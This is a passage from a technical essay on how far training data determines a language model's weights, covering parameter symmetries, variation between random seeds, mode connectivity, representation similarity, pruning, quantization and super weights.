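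A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 free angles, one for each pair of axes. For n = 4,096, that comes to 8,386,560. These angles are counted only once for the whole model, because all the layers share the same residual stream.

Scales add a little more. Each feed-forward unit has one, and so does each of the 4,096 values in each normalisation step, which makes about 19,000 per layer. The whole model then has the following free dimensions:

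| Source of freedom | Without rotary encoding | With rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key products | 16.8 million | 0.1 million |
| Value-output products | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| Scales | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
| Total | 42.6 million | 25.9 million |
| Share of 6.5 billion weights | 0.66% | 0.40% |

Reordering the feed-forward units adds no dimensions and little information. Specifying one of the 11,008! orders in a layer takes about 132,000 bits, while the layer's weights take 3.2 billion bits at 16 bits each.

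For comparison, *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* reports over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters, or about 1%. The share is higher because that model is narrower. Without rotary encoding, the attention products make a share of each layer's weights redundant, roughly equal to the head size divided by six times the model's width. Developers usually widen a model by adding heads of the same size, so the share shrinks as models grow.

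These totals include only the known symmetries. *Complete Characterization* lists the symmetries of each layer separately, so it leaves out the shared rotation. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list for a deep model as a whole. A particular trained model could also have its own hidden symmetries.

A model's outputs also constrain its internal vectors. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two models behave identically, then under standard conditions their final-layer vectors differ only by an invertible linear transformation and a constant shift.

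### When the inputs are only training text

A training corpus contains only some of the possible inputs. The theorems allow any real numbers as inputs, and Rolnick and Körding could choose theirs freely, but text consists of tokens from a fixed list in the combinations that people write. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, cites conditions under which two ReLU networks that agree on only part of the input space must still be the same except for the order and scaling of their neurons. Where such conditions fail, some weights may have no effect on the output for training text, even though they affect it for other inputs.

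Suppose a unit receives two values, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is twice h₁ throughout the training data. The unit computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, which equals (w₁ + 2w₂)h₁ on this data, so the weights (5, 1) and (1, 3) both give 7h₁. But on an input where both values are 1, the first pair gives 6 and the second gives 4. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) proves more generally that if all of a unit's inputs lie in a subspace, its behaviour determines only the part of its weights within that subspace.

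*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* counts the resulting free dimensions. Each linear dependence between activations gives every unit in the next layer a free direction like the one above, so it frees as many dimensions as that layer has units. In the transformer described above, two feed-forward matrices, each with 11,008 outputs, take their input from the residual stream. If training text never moved the stream in one of its 4,096 directions, 22,016 dimensions of these matrices would be free. With 24 such directions, 528,384 dimensions would be free, the same number as from all the layer's attention symmetries with rotary encoding.

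Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so this freedom depends on the tolerance. If activations in some direction have a typical (root-mean-square) size of s, changing a weight on that direction by δ changes the unit's sum by about sδ and raises the loss roughly in proportion to s²δ². In the earlier example of a rare input, s was 0.01 for z, so its weight could be wrong by almost 10 at a tolerance of 0.01.

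The training method can determine weights that the data does not. Developers often use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which pushes a weight towards zero if the loss does not depend on it. A network trained this way tends not to respond to input directions that were absent from its training data. Two training runs may therefore produce the same weight because of the training method rather than the data. However, weight decay does not favour one rotation of a matrix over another, because rotating a matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged.

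Weights can also be free to vary because of how later layers use a unit. Suppose that, on all the training data, raising the sum inside one unit changes the outputs exactly as much as raising the sum inside another. Then adding a small amount to the first unit's incoming weights and subtracting the same amount from the second's leaves the outputs unchanged. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the units' matching effects a linear dependence between gradients, the rates at which the outputs respond to each unit. Each dependence adds at most one free dimension per incoming connection. In some of these directions, larger changes still alter the outputs.

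The weights have further freedom when several ReLU units are active on exactly the same training examples. Suppose two such units have outputs h₁ and h₂, and the next layer computes 5h₁ + 3h₂. Adding the first unit's incoming weights to the second's changes h₂ to h₁ + h₂ on the training examples, because the two units are always positive together or zero together. The next layer can then get the same result by computing 2h₁ + 3(h₁ + h₂). A block of k such units has k² free dimensions, so 100 of them have 10,000, whereas 100 units with different activity patterns have only 100, one for each unit's scale.

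This kind of mixing is not exact for the smoother units that most current language models use instead of ReLUs, but it does carry over to attention heads. If two heads of size 128 always distribute their attention identically on the training data, they have 2 × 128², or 32,768, free dimensions beyond those that every head has.

All these ways of changing the weights leave the output the same, or nearly the same, on every training example. More changes would be possible if only the average loss had to stay the same, because the network could predict some passages better and others worse.

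The evidence supports the claim that "few are free" for transformers if it means that few changes to the weights leave the output the same on every input, since the known symmetries take up less than 1% of the dimensions. The free share could be many times larger if the output only has to stay the same on the training text. For example, if a tenth of the directions entering a matrix carried almost no activity on that text, a tenth of the matrix's weights would be free at a suitable tolerance. Only measurements on trained models, such as measurements of how flat the loss is, can show how much of this freedom exists.

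## Training the same model again with a different random seed

The most direct way to test whether the training data fixes a model's weights is to train the model twice on the same text, changing only the random seed. If it does, both runs should end with the same weights, apart from symmetries such as the order of the units. If the data fixes only the model's outputs on ordinary text, the weights may differ, but the predictions on that text should agree.

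Such repeats are rare because training is expensive. Researchers often use PolyPythias, a public set of fifty runs that van der Wal and colleagues described in 2025. It contains ten runs at each of five sizes of the research model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 740 tokens per parameter for the largest and 21,000 for the smallest. If this ratio were a good guide to how tightly the data determines the parameters, runs of the smallest models would agree best.

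### How far the predictions agree

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs at each size. On 4,662 tokens of text held back from training, they computed the KL divergence between the runs' next-token predictions at many points during training. The runs went through four phases:

- Until about step 16 of 143,000, every network gives all tokens nearly the same probability, so the runs differ little.
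- Between steps 16 and 256, the networks learn how common each token is but still ignore the context. The runs become much more alike.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, the networks start to use context, and the runs move sharply apart.
- From about step 2,000, the runs of the larger models slowly become more alike again. This phase begins as the networks form induction heads, which are attention heads that recognise a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before.

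The loss fell throughout training, even while the runs were moving apart. This can happen if the runs learn the same things in a different order. Suppose two networks both give the correct next word a probability of 10% in each of two contexts, so the loss is 3.3 bits in each. One network then learns the first context and the other learns the second, and each now gives the correct word there a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. Each network's average loss has dropped to about 1.7 bits, but the networks now disagree in both contexts.

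The larger the model, the faster the predictions of its runs converged again. Runs of the smallest models hardly converged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. The ratio of tokens to parameters would suggest the opposite. Even for the larger models, the data may not fully explain the convergence in the last phase. Training usually makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights towards the end, which could bring the predictions closer together without additional text.

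Agreement also depended on the kind of word. The runs reached fairly high agreement on frequent tokens, but on rare tokens they ended further apart than they had been before training. They converged better on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and best on tokens that the finished model could predict almost with certainty. Among the other tokens, it made little difference whether the model's loss on a token was one bit or eight. Errors on rare words add little to the average loss, so training does little to make the runs agree on them.

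Fehlauer and colleagues found roughly the same phases when the models had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The last two phases also appeared in MultiBERT, a set of repeated training runs of a model that fills in missing words. Its public checkpoints start too late to show the first two.

### What the disagreement costs

Another way to measure disagreement is to average the predictions of several runs, which makes them an ensemble, and see how much the loss improves. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the improvement the spread:

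spread = average loss of the single runs − loss of the ensemble

The main version of the ensemble averages the logarithms of the runs' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the next word must be "tea" or "coffee", and one run gives tea 80% while the other gives it 20%. If the word is tea, the first run's loss is 0.32 bits and the second's is 2.32, an average of 1.32. The ensemble gives each word 50%, so its loss is 1 bit, which is 0.32 bits lower than the average. The difference is the same if the word is coffee. With this method, the spread equals the average KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to each run's, so it is zero only if all the runs agree.

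Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread on web pages from August 2026, using several families of public models. Because an ensemble of many runs saves more than a pair, they scaled their results to estimate the saving from a very large ensemble. The table converts three of these results from nats per byte to bits per token.

| Model | Runs | Tokens per parameter | Average loss | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
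| Pythia 14M | 6 | 21,000 | 6.20 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 410M | 8 | 740 | 3.98 | 0.20 |
| Delphi 9.7B | 3 | 17 | 3.17 | 0.12 |

The runs with the fewest tokens per parameter agree best. Delphi and Pythia differ in their training text and recipe as well as their size, but the two Pythia models had the same corpus and the same number of tokens, and the smaller one still has the larger spread. (For Pythia, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left out runs with an unusually high loss, which may make the spread look smaller than it is.)

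Across families, the spread falls with the number of parameters N approximately as

spread ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between 0.08 and 0.20

The spread declines slowly as models grow. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold reduces it by 17% to 37%, and even at the fastest rate, halving it takes 32 times as many parameters. If the trend for Delphi continued to a trillion parameters, the spread would still be about 0.05 bits per token. In some families, including Delphi, the larger models were also trained on more text, so the decline in spread may not be due to size alone.

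These numbers are small next to the total loss, about 4% of it for the largest Delphi model and 5% for the two Pythia models. But much of the total loss is unavoidable because text is unpredictable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part and subtracted it. The spread makes up between 7% and 14% of the remaining loss for the models in the table, depending on the estimate. All the runs share the rest of the avoidable loss, so an ensemble of any number of them would still have it. The data, architecture and training recipe therefore together determine most of a model's errors, as well as most of what it gets right.

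The researchers also rewarded the runs for disagreeing with one another during training. This increased the spread at every size, but it also raised the loss of the individual networks, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. The outputs on ordinary text can therefore vary somewhat between runs.

### More text does not bring the runs together

If the runs disagree because each was trained on too little text, training on more text should make them agree more closely. Quadrupling the number of measurements halves the uncertainty in a fitted slope. The spread between runs behaves much like the square of such an uncertainty, so sixteen times as much text should then cut the spread to about a sixteenth.

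The public models were unsuitable for testing this because their intermediate versions come from the middle of one long schedule, in which the size of the training steps changes along with the amount of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore trained their own networks, which had up to 170 million parameters and read text one byte at a time. They ran a complete schedule for each amount of text. After an initial phase, the spread changed little as the amount of text rose from 25 to 400 bytes per parameter.

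A shortage of data therefore can't be the main reason these runs disagree. Limited capacity is a likelier reason. As with memorised pages, a network without room for every pattern may learn different ones under different seeds and reach almost the same loss. Training on more text doesn't favour one selection of patterns over another if both are about equally good on any amount of text. A larger network has to leave out fewer patterns, which would explain why the spread falls with size.

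This undermines the argument that training data determines a language model because there are so many tokens per parameter. It does not affect the weaker idea that data determines the outputs of large networks more closely than those of small ones. The experiment also used small networks, with only two or three runs per size, and 400 bytes per parameter is only about 85 tokens of ordinary English. Olmo 3 7B trained on ten times as many tokens per parameter. But the smallest Pythia models trained on far more text per parameter than Olmo 3 7B, and their runs did not converge either.

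The same small networks provide evidence about when the differences arise. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a network part of the way, copied it, and continued the copies with the remaining text in different orders. If the copies share the first b of T bytes of training, the fraction of the normal spread that they lose is approximately

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the spread, while sharing the first 0.5% removes about 8%. So two networks with the same starting weights can develop nearly the full spread if they are trained on the text in a different order. Different starting weights also produce nearly the full spread when the order is the same, and changing the order as well increased it by only about 4%.

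On specialised text, such as chess records, folk tunes in letter notation, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, the spread between runs of the public models can be several times higher than on web pages, though it still falls as the models get larger. A test on one run is therefore a weaker guide to other runs when the inputs are unusual, as they often are in tests of safety behaviour.

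### The straight line between two runs

The final weights of two runs look unrelated. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with eight different seeds on 2.5 billion tokens. For each pair of finished networks, with weights A and B, they then built mixtures:

λA + (1 − λ)B, with λ between 0 and 1

The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the straight line between the two networks' losses. Each network had a loss of roughly 3.2 nats, but the loss of the mixtures peaked at about 8.1, and the average barrier was 4.93. Choosing among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at random would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so most of the improvement from training was gone in the worst mixtures.

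Speck and Shepard also repeated runs with the same seed but replaced one passage of 1,024 tokens, less than a millionth of the corpus, early in training. Everything else was bit-for-bit identical. Fifty steps after the replacement, the networks predicted the new passage measurably better than networks that had not seen it. By the end of training, this advantage was no longer detectable, but the weights had moved 44% as far as a new seed would have moved them. The barrier was only 0.15 nats. The data in its exact order, the seed and the hardware together determine the weights, but the training distribution does not, because it could equally well have produced either passage.

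### Matching the units

A high barrier between two seeds does not prove that they found different solutions, because the same solution can appear with its units in a different order. Take the network from the previous section,

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x − 1) + 3 · ReLU(2x − 8)

and a copy with the two units swapped. Both give 4 at x = 3. But averaging their weights position by position mixes each unit with the wrong partner, and gives

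5 · ReLU(1.5x − 4.5)

which is 0 at x = 3. Swapping the copy's units back before averaging would have avoided the problem.

In a real network, the right order of the units is unknown. Weight matching reorders the units of one network to make their incoming and outgoing weights as similar as possible to those of the other. Reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on the order of its neighbours. An exact search would be impractical, so programs improve the order of one layer at a time until the orders stop changing.

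*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) traces the history of the idea. In 2018, two groups found that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained networks, a property called mode connectivity. Entezari and colleagues later conjectured that after the right reordering, even the straight path has low loss, so all runs lie in one loss valley. Ainsworth and colleagues supported this in 2023 with weight matching on image classifiers, but the networks had to be very wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-20, a standard image network, at 32 times its normal width.

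Matching two transformers takes more than reordering their units, because transformers also have the rotations and other symmetries described in the previous section. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), straight paths usually fail at first but often work after researchers account for symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feed-forward units and attention heads and also looked for a rotation of the residual stream. They compared heads by the products of their matrices, so changes to the individual matrices that left the products the same did not matter. They then adjusted the reordering and rotation by gradient descent to reduce the loss of the mixtures.

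They tested this on two small GPT-2-style networks trained on books. The barrier was 4.35 without matching, 1.57 after weight matching and 0.41 after the refinement. When the refinement could reorder but not rotate the residual stream, the barrier was 1.58. With rotation, the barrier fell to zero for image transformers but not for the language models. If the unit is the usual nat, 0.41 is still a sizeable increase in loss. For comparison, the loss on recent web text is about 0.33 nats per token higher for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model than for the 410-million-parameter one.

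*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for two language models of about 10 million parameters, trained for only 1,000 steps. The barrier between them fell from 1.68 to 0.66 with reordering, and to 0.42 when the matching could also reverse signs. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to networks that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, also with similar results.

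The remaining barriers may mean that the language models found different solutions, or only that nobody has found the best match between them. The effect of refining the rotation shows that an ordinary weight-matching search can miss a much better match.

The data would fix the weights only if the two networks had the same weights after matching. A barrier of zero would not be enough, because the matched networks would still have different weights. Every mixture of the two would do equally well, so the weights could change along the line between them without affecting performance.

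Two networks can have a low barrier between them without having learned the same thing. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai reordered units so that each network's signals fell in directions that did not affect the other network's next layer, which let both networks work within one set of weights. They added the weights of a classifier of handwritten digits to those of a classifier of clothing, and the result behaved roughly like an ensemble of the two. Earlier work had obtained low-loss mixtures of very wide networks without reordering, after correcting the overall scale of the outputs. If two different networks can share one set of weights without much interference, neither can need all of its width. This supports the view that many weights are idle, but only for wide image classifiers, which have far more capacity than their tasks require.

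### Similar representations in different coordinates

Researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the internal representations of different networks, which are the vectors each network computes for each token. For each network, they take the inner product of the vectors for every pair of inputs, which gives a table of how similarly the network represents each pair. They then compare the tables. Rotating all of a network's vectors together doesn't change their inner products, so it doesn't change the CKA score.

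CKA between Speck and Shepard's networks, trained from different seeds, ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 depending on the layer. A CKA of 1 means that the tables match perfectly. Comparing the vectors directly, number by number, gave a typical similarity very close to zero. The networks had arranged the inputs similarly but in unrelated coordinates.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, each trained with a different seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's vectors into simpler features, on one version and applied it to the others. In most layers, it reconstructed their vectors less accurately than guessing the average would have. After a single rotation, fitted to a sample of vectors, it captured 85% to 99% of their variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. This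 is what one would expect if the seed determines the rotation of the residual stream and the training data does not.

The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence than they appear for McCann's conclusion that the networks compute the same function in rotated coordinates. In a much smaller network, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors scored between 94% and 98%. A high score can therefore come from matching the mean and covariance, without matching what individual features respond to. When McCann checked whether the same features became active on the same tokens in two Pythia seeds, the average correlation was close to zero before rotation and only between 0.25 and 0.44 after it.

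Coarser comparisons show more agreement. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped how the attention heads of a 3-million-parameter model contribute to predicting different kinds of token, such as numbers, brackets and the ends of words. Four seeds produced very similar maps, with some differences. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute attention over the tokens of a document. Pythia models of the same size but with different seeds agreed at 0.82, while models and their instruction-trained versions agreed at 0.97. This suggests that a new seed alters attention more than instruction training does, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because they come from documents of different lengths.

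### Do all models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued much more broadly that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even if they have different training goals and different kinds of data, such as images and text (The Decoder, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). The representations would converge on a statistical model of the reality behind the data.

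One reason Huh and colleagues gave is that networks tend to find simple representations that fit their data. They expect this tendency to leave larger models with a smaller space of solutions, according to Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Are Converging on the Human Perception of Reality*. Another reason is that larger models perform more tasks, and fewer representations are good for many tasks than for one. This argument is close to the idea that a good model has little freedom left, but it concerns representations, and CKA and similar measures ignore much of the freedom in the weights.

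Similar results have appeared outside language. Researchers at Imperial College London took seven models that predict how atoms interact and mapped them into one shared space, using a set of reference arrangements of atoms. *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that the models organised the arrangements in strikingly similar ways despite differences in their design and data.

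A simpler explanation for why language models are similar is that they learn from much the same text, since many companies use Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this by training pairs of image models and pairs of small language models on datasets that shared anything from none to all of their examples. To isolate the effect of the task, they also trained two networks on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but with different labels to predict, such as the shape for one and the digit for the other. In nearly all the models they tried, representations were more similar when the models shared more data or had more similar tasks, and the two together had the strongest effect.

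So some of the agreement between commercial models may come from their common sources, and that part would not show that they are approaching a single model of reality. The result supports the narrower claim about one corpus, since it suggests that the data shapes the representations.

Some researchers think it is more productive to study where models' representations differ than where they converge. The Quanta article *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* quotes one of them, Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis and thinks they are wrong.

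One way to find such differences is to translate one model's vectors into another's and test whether the second model can use them. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried this with Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters, on questions that take several steps of reasoning. A linear translation produced vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the larger model's own. Adding a small amount of the translated vectors to the larger model's vectors did not improve its answers, and replacing its vectors with the translated ones made the answers worse. At a cosine similarity of 0.97, the part of a translated vector at right angles to the target is still about a quarter of the vector's length, and the information the larger model needed may have been in that part.

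Networks can also work differently inside when their outputs are nearly identical. McCann trained five small transformers to track nested brackets, giving all of them the same fixed input and output weights. The KL divergence between the first network's outputs and those of each other network was at most 0.0002 nats. The weights were far from matching, even after a search over the known symmetries. McCann then disabled ten components of each network in turn. The damage this did in one network correlated only moderately with the damage in another, at 0.52 to 0.69. A better search might have found a closer match between the weights, but the seed still affected how much the networks relied on each component, even on a tiny, fully specified task.

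## Removing and rounding the weights of a trained model

Changing the weights of a trained network and measuring how much worse it performs takes much less computation than repeating the training run. Engineers routinely do this to make models smaller. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantization rounds the weights so that they take up less memory. Some large models work almost as well after pruning has removed half of their weights, which looks like strong evidence that the training data left at least half of them undetermined.

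But being able to remove a weight doesn't mean the data left its value free, and some free weights can't be removed. Suppose that y = 6x and someone fits y = ax + cz, where z is an input unrelated to y. Enough data fixes a at 6 and c at 0. Removing c doesn't change the predictions, but changing it to 5 would ruin them. If they instead fit y = abx, a can take any value except zero as long as b changes to match, but removing a by setting it to zero makes every output zero.

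Pruning tests only one alternative value for each weight, which is zero. If setting a weight of 0.02 to zero barely worsens the model's performance, the data allows a change of about 0.02 in that weight, but a change of 0.2 might still worsen performance substantially.

### Lottery tickets

Even before large language models, pruning could remove over 90% of the weights of some trained networks without making them less accurate, but networks given the pruned shape from the start were harder to train. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) got around this by training a network, removing its smallest weights, resetting the others to their values from before training, and training again. They got the smallest networks that still worked by repeating this cycle, removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each time.

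In a network that recognises handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights learned faster than the whole network, and one with 3.6% did about as well. Frankle and Carbin call such subnetworks winning tickets. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains a winning ticket.

The starting values mattered too. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same subnetworks new random values, accuracy began to fall with 21% of the weights left, instead of 2.9%. The training images alone therefore did not determine which weights the network needed, because a selection that works with one set of starting values may work badly with another. They also conjectured, without testing it, that ordinary training finds and trains one of these subnetworks. Supporters of the view that most weights are idle rely more on this conjecture than on the experiments.

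*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that in deeper networks, the method finds tickets only if the remaining weights are reset to their values from slightly after the start of training. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that resetting the weights this way produced tickets in transformers. The success of such subnetworks therefore depends on early training as well as on their random starting values.

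Training a large pretrained model repeatedly takes too much compute, so Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, removed the smallest weights once, without retraining. Performance fell slowly at first, then much faster once the share of weights removed passed a certain point. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, summarise the finding as showing that 30% to 50% of the weights can be removed, and that within this range the simple method matched the compute-intensive search for tickets. However, pruning a finished model cannot show whether the remaining weights could have learned the task on their own.

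### Choosing which weights to remove

Removing the smallest weights works badly in some of the largest models. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) tested this on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The model kept its accuracy only until 10% of its weights were set to zero, and it collapsed beyond 30%.

A small weight can have a large effect if it multiplies a large number. Suppose a unit computes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is usually about 10 and x₂ about 1. The terms contribute about 5 and 2, so removing the larger weight changes the output less. Such differences in input size are common in large language models, where a few internal values can be about 100 times as large as the rest.

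Wanda, a method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, takes this into account. It runs 128 passages of text through the model and gives each weight the score

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over all the tokens. To reach 50% sparsity, Wanda removes the half of each output's weights with the lowest scores. It then runs the text through the pruned layer to get the inputs for the next layer, and repeats the procedure there. The remaining weights keep their trained values.

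SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, also prunes one layer at a time but adjusts the remaining weights after each removal. It tries to keep the layer's outputs on the sample text as close as possible to the original ones. Let H be the matrix of inner products between the layer's inputs, with one row and one column per input. Removing weight w_m then adds a squared error of at least

ε = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

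and the adjustment that achieves this minimum is

δ = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) · (column m of H⁻¹)

For example, suppose a unit computes 3x₁ + 2x₂, where each input has an average square of 1 and their product averages 0.8. Setting the second weight to zero and leaving the first unchanged gives an average squared error of 4. If the first weight is also raised by 1.6, the amount given by the formula, the unit computes 4.6x₁ and the error falls to 1.44.

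Each output loses different weights, so an exact solution would require a separate matrix inversion for every output. SparseGPT avoids this by processing the inputs in a fixed order and adjusting only the weights on later inputs, which lets all the outputs share the same inverse matrices. In each block of 128 inputs, it removes the weights with the smallest ε. With this approximation, SparseGPT prunes OPT-175B in under four and a half hours. Wanda is simpler because it ignores correlations between inputs. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the square of its score equals ε.

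The adjustment shows that the redundancy lies in combinations of weights. In the example, removing either weight alone does considerable damage, but raising one while lowering the other does much less. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal, the unit would need only one of the two weights, adjusted to make up for the other. Pruning would then remove one, even though both had affected the output.

When a combination like this is completely free, the weights can move along it until one of them reaches zero. Pruning can therefore remove one weight for each free combination. It can also remove weights that the data fixes close to zero, so a layer may have more removable weights than free combinations.

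### How much a model loses

Sun and colleagues tested both methods on Meta's LLaMA models. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests, in per cent, before and after removing half of the weights.

| Model | Original | Smallest weights removed | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 60.0 | 46.9 | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 67.0 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 59.7 | 51.1 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
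| LLaMA-2 70B | 67.1 | 60.9 | 67.3 | 67.0 |

The largest models lost almost no performance. Frantar and Alistarh likewise found that pruning harms larger models less, and they removed more than 100 billion weights from OPT-175B with little effect. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and models trained on more text per parameter tend to lose more performance when their weights are removed or rounded.

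Loss is a stricter test than accuracy. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, removed half of the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Its perplexity rose by 30% when they chose the weights with Wanda, and more than a hundredfold when they removed the smallest weights instead. A rise of 30% adds 0.26 nats per token, and two training runs with different seeds would normally differ by much less. The half chosen with Wanda was therefore not free at a tolerance based on the difference between seeds.

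Wang and Bagci also measured how much damage eight models could take. They increased each kind of damage to lower a model's score on a set of short tests, corrected for guessing, from 95% of its original level down to 8%. In the most sensitive model, zeroing 0.5% of the weights at random lowered the score to the 95% level, whereas it took 17% with Wanda and 19% with SparseGPT. Zeroing 24% at random lowered even the most robust model to the 8% level, whereas it took 75% with Wanda and 83% with SparseGPT. If most weights were unused, zeroing a random quarter of all the weights should do less harm than this. Pruning succeeds because it carefully selects the weights to remove.

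### Rounding to four bits

A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the range of a block of weights into equal steps. If the weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, the steps are 0.05 wide, and a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. For a block of 128 weights that follow a bell curve, the typical rounding error is about a tenth of their standard deviation.

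Random errors of that size would harm some models. When Wang and Bagci added random noise to all the weights, noise of about 2% of the standard deviation was enough to slightly damage the most sensitive model, while it took 46% to nearly ruin the most robust one. GPTQ, a widely used rounding method, limits the damage in the same way as SparseGPT. After rounding some weights, it adjusts the remaining ones so that the errors partly cancel.

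Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights of OPT-175B and rounded the rest to 4 bits, and the model's perplexity hardly rose. Storing the remaining weights takes an average of 2 bits per original weight, and recording which ones remain takes about 1 more. The model therefore needs about 3 bits per original weight instead of 16, and the other 13 made almost no difference to its predictions on ordinary text.

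Rounding weights to fewer than four bits does more harm, especially in small models. Wang and Bagci recalculated published results for 3-bit weights on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. After correcting for guessing, they found that a model with 7 billion parameters lost 38% of its score and one with 70 billion lost 10%.

Rounding therefore suggests that the data fixes a typical weight to only a few binary digits, provided the other weights can adjust. This is close to the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found networks could memorise, but the two figures measure different things and may agree by coincidence. The data can still constrain a weight that it fixes only imprecisely, just as noisy measurements determine the slope of a fitted line even if its second decimal place is uncertain. Rounding shows that all the weights can move a short distance together,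 but it provides little evidence about whether any of them could move far.

### One weight that the model cannot lose

The average weight can be rounded crudely with little effect, but a few weights matter a great deal. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting a single weight to zero in Llama-7B leaves the model unable to write coherent text. For comparison, the researchers kept this weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than it.

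| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| One super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |

The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an unusually large input. The result stays in the residual stream through all the later layers, at the same position and size for every prompt. Without the super weight, the model gives too much probability to common words. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, but the damaged model's most probable word was "the", at 9%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the large value it normally produces, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy.

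Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, and none has more than six. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the effect in five models. For example, removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights from the same type of matrix and saw no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because a weight's size is a poor indicator of whether it is one. Yu and colleagues instead find super weights by looking for very large values entering and leaving a layer.

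Not every model seems to have them. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for such large values in several mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Removing the suspected weights left only Qwen3-MoE unable to produce coherent text. Wesel suggests that most of these models spread the work too evenly for one weight to become essential, but did not test this explanation.

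A weight can be indispensable without having a precisely determined value. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3, and some factor slightly improved accuracy in every model size they tried. Changing many large weights at once can do far more harm. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B on science questions, its accuracy fell from 61% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, although they tried this with only one seed. The data seems to constrain some weights far more tightly than others, and a single figure for bits per weight doesn't show this.

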